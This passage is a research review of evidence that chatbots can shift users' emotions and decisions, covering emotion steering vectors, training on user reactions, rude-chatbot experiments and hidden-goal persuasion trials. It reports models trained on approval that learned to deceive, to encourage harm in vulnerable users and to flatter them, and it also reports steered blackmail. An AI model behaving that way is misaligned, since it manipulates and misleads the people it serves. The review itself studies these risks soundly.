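As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers directly while the model is writing. To build a vector for fear, researchers can run many frightened texts through the model and average the activations, do the same for texts expressing other emotions, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, *v*, is a direction that distinguishes fear from the rest. They then add a multiple of it to the model's activations, *a*:

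$$\hat{a} = a + \lambda v$$

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the steering. Real layers have thousands of activations, but if a layer had only two, (2.0, 1.0), and the fear vector were (−0.5, 1.5), then λ = 0.2 would change them to (1.9, 1.3). With λ = 0 the model behaves normally, and a negative λ pushes it away from the emotion.

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested this method with human readers. They built vectors from Reddit comments that other researchers had labelled by emotion, and had a version of Meta's Llama 3 respond to 19 different requests at eight strengths. Then 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of the resulting texts. The average rating of the intended emotion, on a scale from 0 to 7, changed as follows:

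| Emotion | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

The method worked for every emotion except surprise. The unsteered texts already seemed fairly joyful, which fits the drift toward pleasantness that Fazzi and colleagues found. Stronger steering made the texts harder to understand, so an adversary could not keep increasing the fear without making the chatbot noticeably odd. Readers also saw more disgust and sadness in texts that Diallo and colleagues had steered toward anger. This overlap would be a problem for anyone trying to influence a decision, because anger and sadness affect people's choices differently.

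Readers were told to rate the emotion the text conveyed, not the emotion they felt, so these numbers don't show that the fearful texts frightened anyone. Each text was also a single response rather than part of a conversation.

Steering a chatbot with emotion vectors can change more than its tone. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Steering with these vectors changed which activities the model claimed to prefer and how often it flattered users or resorted to blackmail in tests. The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. Someone who steers a chatbot toward an emotion might therefore also change its behaviour in ways they had not planned.

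Steering vectors appeal to researchers mainly because a multiplier, λ, controls their strength. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied λ as pharmacologists vary the dose of a drug. Their vector could make a larger version of Llama either more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and eager to bond. They created five versions of the chatbot, from λ = −1 (cold and formal) to λ = +1 (very warm). In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, while the replies stayed about as coherent as before.

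Researchers can vary the steering strength continuously and plot how the effect changes. In the large trials that Kirk and colleagues later ran, several effects peaked at intermediate warmth, and a trial comparing only a cold chatbot with a very warm one would have missed those peaks. They could have described different degrees of warmth in a prompt, but prompts gave them less control. One step in λ, the steering strength, changed a model's rated relationship-seeking about three times as much as the equivalent step in a prompt to GPT-4o, and 1.3 times as much as in a prompt to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

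Users can also undo a prompt without knowing it exists. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the prompted models' ratings shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model. If the same is true of vectors for unpleasant emotions, asking a chatbot steered to be hostile to be nicer would have little effect.

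Making the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. Scores on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% between the coldest and warmest settings that Kirk and colleagues tried, which covered a slightly wider range than the settings they used in the trials. Some of the effects of warmth on people could therefore be effects of flattery.

Activation steering requires access to the model's internals, so an adversary would need to run an open-weight model or work for the company that runs a closed one.

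### Training on the user's reaction

Reinforcement learning can target the other party's reaction, which none of the experiments on these three methods did. In this kind of training, a model produces replies, a scoring rule gives each one a number called a reward, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward depends on the user's next message, the model learns to influence what the user writes.

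Su, Jhan and colleagues (2021), in *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*, trained a chatbot to draw a chosen emotion from its conversation partner. The eight target emotions included joy, hope, anger, sadness and anxiety. The chatbot trained with three other chatbots. One had learned from film dialogue, another from Reddit discussions, and the third retrieved ready-made sentences from a collection of emotional conversations. After each exchange, a classifier rated the valence and arousal of the partner's reply, and the chatbot scored higher the closer these were to the target emotion.

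With that reward alone, the chatbot produced repetitive replies that had little to do with the conversation. Su and colleagues therefore added a second reward for coherence, which was high when an ordinary language model would also have considered the reply likely. A weight *w* between 0 and 1 set the balance:

$$R = w\,R_{\text{emotion}} + (1 - w)\,R_{\text{coherence}}$$

Anxiety was among the easiest emotions to induce. Before training, the partners' replies scored about 1.8 on the researchers' measure of distance from anxiety. Training the chatbot with a single partner reduced this to between 0.7 and 0.8, and training it with all three reduced it to about 0.5. The chatbot did about as well with a partner it had not encountered in training. Training improved results more for negative emotions than for positive ones, possibly in part because the partners started out fairly cheerful, which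 left more room to make them less so.

Su and colleagues also tried the chatbot on 19 people, mostly students, who read short exchanges and wrote replies. Lower scores meant that the replies were closer to anxiety. Replies to the untrained chatbot scored 0.41, already closer to anxiety than replies to any of the other chatbots. Of the four trained versions, one lowered the score to 0.27, another barely changed it, at 0.39, and the other two raised it to 0.46 and 0.47. Su and colleagues concluded that their method could make people write anxiously, but with so few participants and such mixed scores, this is weak evidence. They also scored what participants wrote without asking how they felt, and someone who writes an anxious reply to an anxious message may just be responding appropriately.

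Su and colleagues hoped to build supportive digital companions but acknowledged that others could use the method to arouse anxiety, sadness or anger. More recent work uses similar rewards for benevolent purposes. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a reward of +1 if a simulated user's next emotion is positive, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is negative. *RLVER* (2025) uses a simulated user's final emotion score, from 0 to 100, as the reward. *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, so that the model can learn which replies helped.

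An adversary could in principle train a chatbot by rewarding it for causing simulated users distress instead of relief. The result would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones. The experiment with 19 people suggests that what a model learns from simulated users doesn't always work on real people.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Companies want to train chatbots on users' reactions because this feedback is free and plentiful. The usual aim is approval, such as a thumbs-up. But this rewards any reply that wins approval, whether or not it helps the user.

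In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and trained it further to win approval from simulated users. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, and others wanted a booking, advice on a risky choice, or an answer to a political question. Nobody instructed the model to manipulate anyone, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and violence in users who welcomed this, and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

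The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from clues in their background and to treat everyone else properly. The average reward shows why being rare did not protect them:

$$\text{average reward} = 0.98 \times R_{\text{other users}} + 0.02 \times R_{\text{vulnerable users}}$$

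If the model could not tell the two groups apart, encouraging harm would please the 2% but annoy the 98%, so training would discourage it. Once the model can tell them apart, it can harm the small group without annoying the large one.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking conversations, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go in such weather. This is quite close to emotional manipulation and harder to catch than a lie. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Reading the model's written reasoning would not have revealed obvious ill intent, since it nearly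 always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their feedback was unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real people who reward harmful replies would still be enough to train a chatbot to give them. This is plausible, but a real company would have more safeguards, and its vulnerable users might be harder for the chatbot to identify.

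Later work at Meta tested this kind of training on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply, while also rewarding it for helpfulness and safety. In a live randomised trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, a rise from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

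Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model also learned to say goodbye more often, which nobody had planned. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot kept saying farewell to people who had not finished. Han and colleagues did not report that it manipulated vulnerable users, and they did not measure how users felt. Their trial is evidence from a commercial product that training on approval can produce unplanned behaviour, but the more harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues describe comes only from simulations.

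The goodbyes also show how much a chatbot's behavior depends on the signal a company chooses to train it on. Hearts rewarded the chatbot for ending the conversation. Han and colleagues mention other signals a company could use, such as whether the user keeps talking or comes back the next day. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations would not be rewarded for saying goodbye early, and it might learn to use guilt or worry if those kept people from leaving.

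## Can a chatbot make people anxious, sad or angry?

A few minutes with a rude or gloomy chatbot can put people in a worse mood, even when they know it is a machine. The evidence is strongest for irritation and a general drop in how pleasant people feel, and much weaker for anxiety. Some experiments have found no effect, and in one, people felt better after talking to a rude chatbot than after talking to a neutral one. Most of the findings come from experiments in which researchers deliberately steered the chatbot to worsen people's moods, for a few minutes at a time.

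### Rude and gloomy chatbots

*The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (Tadić, Gligorijević and colleagues, 2014) describes an early test. Co-author Marcin Skowron and colleagues had first reported it in 2011. Ninety-one people chatted for seven minutes with each of three versions of a bot that played a bartender. The bot predated modern language models and relied on scripts and templates. The positive version was polite and sympathetic, the negative one picked quarrels, and the neutral one stuck to bartending and ignored any mention of feelings. Participants met the three versions in random order and knew they were talking to a program.

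After each chat, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 5, including ones about whether they had enjoyed the conversation and whether they had noticed a negative emotional change in themselves. The bot's attitude affected all seven ratings. The largest effects were on the two statements about emotional change. These effects went in the expected direction, but Tadić and colleagues don't report their size.

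Participants also used more angry words and fewer pleasant ones with the quarrelsome bot, but the overall tone of their messages was lower in arousal, and they neither retaliated nor tried to take control. They wrote as much as before and replied as quickly, so an operator who tracked only how much people typed would not have noticed a problem.

One weakness is that participants read the seven statements before their first chat, so they knew the researchers were interested in whether the bot would change their mood. Some may have reported what they thought was expected. They also judged the change from memory instead of rating their mood before and after. According to Krenn, Schreitter and Skowron (2012), the participants were all Polish but chatted in English, and women and men reacted differently to the bot's attitude.

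In a more recent experiment for a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Does it matter who is rude*, Ludlage (2026) had 104 people chat for about four minutes with GPT-5-mini, which she had instructed to be either polite or rude. She told half of them that they were talking to another participant. On the PANAS questionnaire, people who got the rude version reported significantly more negative affect, including irritation and anger. Whether they thought they were talking to a person or a chatbot made no significant difference, but with only about 26 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

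The polite version kept to light subjects such as hobbies, while the rude one challenged and dismissed what people said, so some of the irritation may have come from the disagreement rather than the rudeness. Ludlage also ruled out slurs, threats and hateful content, which an adversary might use.

Most adversaries would want to avoid open rudeness, because it would reveal the manipulation. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that were gloomy but not insulting. They randomly assigned 360 people to one of eight versions of a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Four versions were optimistic and four were pessimistic, dwelling on loss and death. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified the chatbot's attitude.

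Participants chatted for three minutes, made a decision about donating, and then rated their feelings. Those who had talked to a pessimistic chatbot rated their mood 1.85 points less pleasant and felt 1.17 points less in control, with no detectable difference in arousal. This pattern looks more like sadness than anxiety or anger, which both involve high arousal.

The chatbot's personality accounted for about 15% of the variation in how pleasant people felt. For two groups of equal size, a share of variation $R^2$ converts to Cohen's *d* as follows:

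$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1 - R^2}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{0.85}} \approx 0.84$$

This figure is rough because it counts the whole 15% as the effect of pessimism, although the chatbots also varied in how authoritative and how emotional they were. Genç and colleagues call the effect medium, but a *d* of 0.84 would usually count as large. Either way, it is a substantial effect for a three-minute conversation. However, the subject, dying animals, probably caused much of the sadness. The experiment had no comparison group that read about the subject instead, so it doesn't show that a chatbot saddens people more than a page of text would. People also found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent.

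### When rudeness was more fun

*Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (Skowron, Rank and colleagues, 2014) reports the opposite result with the same family of bots that Tadić and colleagues describe. This time the bot played a stranger getting acquainted online, and each chat lasted only two minutes. Forty-eight students talked to a neutral version and a rude one. The neutral bot asked about favourite foods, while the rude bot told one student that they looked underage and that there was nothing interesting in Germany.

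On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the negative change in their feelings at 3.65 after the rude bot and 5.30 after the neutral one. They also enjoyed the rude bot more, trusted it more and were more eager to talk to it again. The effect was large. After setting aside stable differences between people, the choice of bot accounted for 28% of the variation in negative change. A smaller repeat of the study with different pictures of the bot gave very similar results.

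Skowron and colleagues suggest that the neutral bot was boring and that mild provocation from a machine was entertaining, at least over two minutes and about seven remarks. This is plausible, but it is still odd that small talk about pasta left students feeling distinctly worse. Other students who read the transcripts found the rude bot ruder than the neutral one, but no funnier. The participants' own messages don't fit their ratings either, since they were less positive with the rude bot than with the neutral one.

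These results may differ from Ludlage's because of what the insults were about. A scripted bot that calls a whole country dull is easier to laugh off than a modern model that dismisses what the user has just said. No experiment has compared the two directly.

### Does a chatbot's mood rub off?

If emotional contagion explains these effects, a chatbot could make people sad just by sounding sad, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

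In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied smart replies, the ready-made answers that a messaging app offers users. They assigned 291 pairs of people to discuss a policy issue with positive suggestions, negative suggestions, Google's ordinary suggestions or none. Conversations with negative suggestions contained more negative language than those with positive ones (*d* = 0.352). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen conversation from the negative group would be more negative than one from the positive group about 60% of the time.

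Hohenstein and colleagues used VADER to score the words, and did not measure mood. When they left out messages sent by tapping a suggestion, the differences between the groups almost disappeared. The negative suggestions had added negative words to people's messages without making people write more negatively themselves. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 219 pairs, the messages people wrote themselves did become more positive when their partner used more smart replies, which tend to be cheerful.

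In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), Heffner, Qin and colleagues had 334 people talk to a chatbot about three topics each, for about five minutes per topic, while another 193 wrote short journal entries. The topics ranged from gratitude to guilt and depression. Afterwards, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. People who had talked to the chatbot were happier than those who had written journal entries on nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was greatest for the unpleasant ones.

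The chatbot's tone predicted how happy people felt afterwards, even after allowing for the tone of their own messages. The coefficients were 0.94 for the chatbot's sentiment and 1.19 for the participant's. If these are in the raw units of the two scales, a drop of one point out of ten in the chatbot's sentiment would go with a drop of about one point out of 100 in happiness. This is only a correlation, because Heffner and colleagues did not assign people to cheerful or gloomy chatbots. Their chatbot was also more positive than the user in 90% of cases. The study shows that a benign chatbot can lift people's mood, but it is only weak evidence that a hostile one could lower it.

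Heffner and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether a conversation goes better or worse than expected. Their model predicts happiness from a series of "sentiment prediction errors", each the difference between the tone of a participant's message and the tone the model treats as expected:

$$\text{Happiness} \sim \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i \cdot \text{sPE}_i$$

The model compares a person's first message with a neutral 5 out of 10, and later messages with the first. If someone's first message about a low period scores 3 and their last scores 6, the first error is −2 and the last is +3. The first message had the most weight (2.20), followed by the last (0.97). The weight on those in between (0.55) was not clearly different from zero. If the model is right, a chatbot that was gloomy throughout might do less harm than one that left people feeling worse than they had at the start. Nobody has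 tested the model with a chatbot that tries to make people feel worse.

*Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction (2025)* gives more direct evidence against simple emotional contagion. In conversations between chatbots and real users, the chatbots adapted to the users' emotional tone much more than the users adapted to the chatbots'. Simulated users followed the chatbot's tone more closely than real users did, so experiments with simulated users, including several in the previous section, may exaggerate how easily a chatbot can change someone's emotions.

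A bad-tempered exchange with a chatbot may make people more hostile to others. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI*, told some participants to blame ChatGPT for its work and others to praise it. Participants then wrote to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to run a test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it. The participants were following instructions rather than reacting to provocation by the chatbot, and the study measured the wording of their emails, not their mood. It suggests that an adversary who got users to quarrel with a chatbot might make them harsher toward colleagues.

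### The Facebook experiment

The best-known study of emotional contagion online was far larger than any of these, but its effect was far smaller. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. For some users, it hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, some of those that contained negative words. Adam Kramer, a researcher at the company, and two co-authors published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

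When people saw fewer positive posts, their own posts contained about ten fewer positive words per ten thousand (*d* = 0.02) and about four more negative words per ten thousand (*d* = 0.001). With a *d* of 0.02, a random member of one group would score higher than a random member of the other 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Like the smart-reply experiment, this one measured the words people used and did not include any questions about how they felt.

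Hiding a few posts is a much weaker treatment than talking to someone for several minutes, so chatbots could have larger effects. But the result does show how little a slight change in emotional tone may achieve. Kramer and his co-authors replied that tiny effects matter on a large enough network, where they could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Effects that small would interest a state that wanted to demoralise a population, but not someone who wanted to hurt one person.

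The study caused an outcry. Facebook relied on its terms of use as consent and gave people no chance to opt out. Cornell University, where both co-authors had worked on the study, had not put it through a full ethics review, because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent. Few researchers would want to repeat the experience, and ethics committees have good reason to refuse trials that might really hurt people. This probably helps explain why experiments on hostile chatbots are short, mild and small, so they may understate what an adversary could do.

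### Threat and loss

People also react to what a message means for them. Criticism threatens their standing, and silence from a companion chatbot may mean losing a relationship. Psychologists call this judgement an appraisal, and it could cause fear or sadness whether or not the chatbot sounds frightened or sad.

The clearest evidence that text on a screen can cause anxiety comes from outside chatbot research. *An experimental online study on the impact of negative social media comments* (Ai and von Mühlenen, 2025) asked 128 adults to share posts on a simulated forum, then showed them negative, neutral or positive comments. The negative comments raised anxiety and lowered mood compared with the neutral and positive ones. Younger adults became more anxious than older ones. A chatbot that criticised something a user had written might well have a similar effect, but people may care less about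 criticism from a machine than from other people.

Being ignored by a machine can hurt people. In *How low can you go*, researchers convinced people that they were playing an online ball-tossing game against a computer, then had the game exclude them. The players reported lower levels of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence, and the harm was comparable to being excluded by people.

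Two later experiments found weaker effects. Skowron and colleagues had their bartender bot chat with two people at once for 15 minutes while favouring one of them. It gave the other short answers, never started a conversation with them and sometimes ignored them. The 85 participants clearly noticed the difference in attention, but the neglected ones did not report feeling worse. The bartender was friendly overall, and they still had another person to talk to. *Beyond Attention (2025)*, a study of exclusion by a robot, likewise found that exclusion did not automatically lower people's mood. Feeling excluded explained why their psychological needs went unmet, but not changes in their mood.

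The people in these experiments had known the chatbot for only minutes, so they had nothing to lose. The experiments can't show how someone would react to losing a companion they had talked to for months. No ethics committee would let researchers take one away to find out, but a company did something close to that in February 2023.

### When Replika changed

Luka, the company that runs Replika, blocked erotic role-play with its companion chatbots around the time Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Chatbots that had sent affectionate messages for months or years began to deflect intimate ones. Many users complained that their partner had become cold or turned into someone else, and moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined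 before February.

The Replika app update was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare people before and after. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) examined users' reactions and ran follow-up experiments. They found that users saw the updated companion as a different individual. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. This supports the explanation that users were distressed because they felt they had lost someone, which can happen without the chatbot sounding sad.

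Luka did not set out to upset anyone, so this was a commercial decision with unintended harm. The evidence has obvious limits: nobody assigned users to the change at random, and the people who posted about it were probably among the most upset. Even so, it is better evidence of serious distress than any of the laboratory experiments, and the cause was a product update that affected a great many users at once. (A later section covers the distress of separation from a companion more generally.)

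### Brooding and pushing back

Rumination, which means going over a painful subject again and again, could make a brief upset last. In the study by Heffner and colleagues, people who wrote alone were least happy after writing about hurt feelings and happiest after writing about gratitude. Thinking about a painful subject for a minute is evidently enough to lower someone's mood, and a chatbot can choose the subject. But those people recalled something only once, and none of the experiments above checked whether people kept brooding after the conversation. Rumination is therefore a reasonable guess about how a chatbot might do lasting harm, but it hasn't been tested directly.

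Reactance is the resistance people feel when someone seems to be trying to control them, and it typically involves anger. *Polite But Boring (2026)*, a study of chatbots that comment on users' intended actions, measures reactance partly by asking whether the message made people angry. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions (2025)* also measured anger, after manipulative goodbyes. Reactance could explain some of the irritation in Ludlage's experiment, where the rude chatbot kept challenging people. It explains the response to the quarrelsome bartender less well, since the people who talked to it became passive instead of fighting back.

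### What nobody has tested

No experiment described here shows that a chatbot can cause an anxiety disorder. Diagnosing one depends on symptoms that persist and interfere with someone's life, but participants in these studies gave their ratings within minutes of a conversation. The studies also provide little evidence about ordinary anxiety. Ludlage's clearest results were for irritation and anger, and the pessimistic charity chatbots did not raise arousal.

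The researchers also didn't check whether people still felt worse the next day. With repeated use, the effect might build up, or people might get used to the chatbot's manner or stop using it. Research on supportive chatbots gives a rough idea of how much chatbots affect mood. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review, combined 11 studies of adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced negative affect by 0.27 standard deviations compared with controls, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.53. A hostile chatbot wouldn't necessarily do as much harm as a supportive one does good, because people cooperate with help and tend to resist or avoid abuse.

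The largest gap in the evidence concerns the realistic threat of an adversary steering a current model to make a trusting user feel worse over weeks. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are well behind today's best models, and their users in these experiments were paid or curious strangers who chatted for a few minutes. The steering was also crude, with the same tone used for everyone. A companion chatbot that remembered a user's worries could return to the most painful one, and no published trial has measured the effect of doing so.

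## Does a chatbot with a hidden goal change what people choose?

Some adversaries care about a user's feelings only as a way to change a decision. Experiments suggest that a chatbot with a hidden goal can change what people choose, sometimes substantially, but there is little sign that appealing to fear and guilt works best.

The main evidence comes from three experiments in which chatbots were deliberately set up to steer people against their own interests. All three recorded choices or beliefs but not moods, so they can show that a hidden goal changed a decision, but not that a particular feeling caused the change.

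### Bad advice about money and feelings

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each, either all financial or all emotional. For each decision, participants read about someone's situation, rated four options from 1 to 10, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The financial decisions involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, and criticism at work.

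Each scenario had one best option. In the emotional scenarios, it was to tackle the problem actively, for instance by looking at it differently and getting support from others. The other three were withdrawing, venting without reflection, and blaming oneself, all of which can make anxiety and depression more likely in the long run. In the financial scenarios, the bad options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees.

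Participants talked to one of three randomly assigned chatbots, all based on GPT-4o. The neutral one tried to help. The manipulative one had a hidden goal of steering the participant toward a particular bad option. The third had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. The table shows how often participants moved to a harmful option or to the best one.

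| Chatbot | To a harmful option, emotional | To the best option, emotional | To a harmful option, financial | To the best option, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 59.6% | 4.4% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal. The figures in the table, which come from the results section, are more likely to be right because they fit the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report. They use Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two percentages:

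$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.614} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.283} \approx 0.68$$

The reported value is also 0.68, but the abstract's figures would give about 0.54. In both sets of figures, the hidden goal increased harmful shifts by more than 25 percentage points.

Harmful shifts include moves from one bad option to another, so 42.3% is not the share of people who gave up the best option. Each group also had only about 40 people, and the percentages count each person three times, once per scenario, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the wide gap in the emotional scenarios.

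Giving the chatbot a list of named tactics made almost no difference to how often people shifted. But the chatbot without the list still had instructions to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and weak points before replying. Like the other two chatbots, it also had the participant's scores on a short personality test. GPT-4o had probably learned most of the tactics already, so an adversary would need no training in psychology to use such a chatbot.

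Giving the chatbot a list of tactics may have made its manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants who talked to the chatbot with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the manipulative chatbot without it and none for the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% of each chatbot's users mentioned such signs. There, 86.4% thought the manipulative chatbot without the list was helpful, almost the same as the 87.1% for the neutral one.

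### Larger trials with real money

Participants in that experiment lost nothing by choosing badly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) added small real stakes and used a far larger sample. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, and involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, and they used the company's Gemini 3 Pro model.

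Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they might rate their support for police use of live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented supplements. One group then turned over information cards. The other two groups had at least five exchanges with a chatbot whose hidden goal was to push them toward one side.

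Under *explicit steering*, the system prompt instructed the model to use manipulative techniques. Under *non-explicit steering*, it gave only the goal and an instruction not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The information cards were also one-sided, so the comparison is stricter than Sabour and colleagues' comparison with a neutral chatbot because it measures what a conversation adds to reading one-sided information.

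Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. In the finance studies, 327 people who began on the opposite side from the explicitly steered chatbot changed sides and 175 did not. Among the card readers who began on the opposite side from their cards, 153 changed and 282 did not. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{327/175}{153/282} \approx 3.44$$

In the first group, 65% changed sides, compared with 35% in the second. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards. Each cell below gives the figure for explicit steering first, then the figure for non-explicit steering.

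| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Held the same view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Agreed to a step such as signing a petition | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or risked bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The chatbots were most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the non-explicit version was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Participants in the health studies found the chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because the model's safety training made it cautious about medical subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. They were written as reviews from other users, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

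Actions changed less than opinions. In finance, 62% of people who had talked to the explicitly steered chatbot risked some of a small bonus on their investment plan, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. Participants invested in whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so this result shows greater commitment to a plan rather than obedience to the chatbot. In the policy studies, about 40% of people signed a petition after explicit steering, compared with 34% after reading the cards, but the difference in donations could be due to chance.

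Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in only five of 12. Indians were more likely to take a practical step or commit money in the policy and health studies, though fewer of them strengthened their original view. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their original views on policy and to donate. These comparisons combine people who talked to a chatbot with people who read cards, so they don't show that chatbots influence people more in one country than in another. Some of the differences may only reflect how readily people in each place sign petitions or spend a bonus.

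### Harmful goals and benign ones

Shen and colleagues studied hidden goals in everyday advice, which is less clear-cut than a choice between two funds. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States pick a question they might ask a chatbot about work, money, privacy, health or relationships. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and rated the statement again. Some chatbots had a harmful hidden goal, such as encouraging overwork or extracting personal details. Others had a benign hidden goal, such as encouraging rest or protecting privacy, and the rest had none.

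Beliefs moved an average of 5.83 points toward the hidden goal, compared with 1.44 points in the groups without one. The effect is small (*d* = 0.20), but it combines two very different results. Harmful goals moved beliefs by about 10 points, while benign goals had roughly no effect or moved them slightly away from the goal. Ten points is a little under half the standard deviation in those groups, so many people moved much further than the average and many others did not move or moved away.

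This does not mean that people find bad advice more convincing than good advice. Most participants presumably already agreed that rest and privacy are good, so a benign chatbot had little room to increase their agreement. Shen and colleagues offer the same explanation. A harmful chatbot promoted beliefs that people tended to reject, so it had more room to change their minds.

Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant did not help it change their beliefs. In half of the conditions, the chatbot received a profile of the participant's personality, moral values, life goals and demographic details, and was told to tailor its replies to it. When the chatbot had a harmful goal, beliefs moved by 10.38 points with the profile and 9.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It remains unclear whether a user's worries, remembered by a companion chatbot, would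 help more than questionnaire scores.

Shen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 115 people and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Beliefs changed by an average of 15.8 points, compared with 15.7 in the original study. These averages count movement in either direction and include the chatbots with no hidden goal, so they show that people's ratings changed about as much with both models, but they don't show that both models are equally good at manipulation.

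### Making people feel good or bad

In the study by Sabour and colleagues, the chatbot with the list of tactics could choose among them, and it mostly chose pleasant ones. In the emotional scenarios, 45.8% of its replies tried to create pleasant feelings and 5.1% tried to make the participant feel guilty. In the financial scenarios, the shares were 29.8% and 2.4%. The chatbot diverted attention and offered justifications more often in the financial scenarios, and it used false urgency in 3.0% of replies, compared with 0.3% in the emotional scenarios.

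These figures show which tactics GPT-4o tended to use, but not how well they worked. Its developer had trained it to be agreeable, so it might have used charm more often than threats even if threats would have influenced people more.

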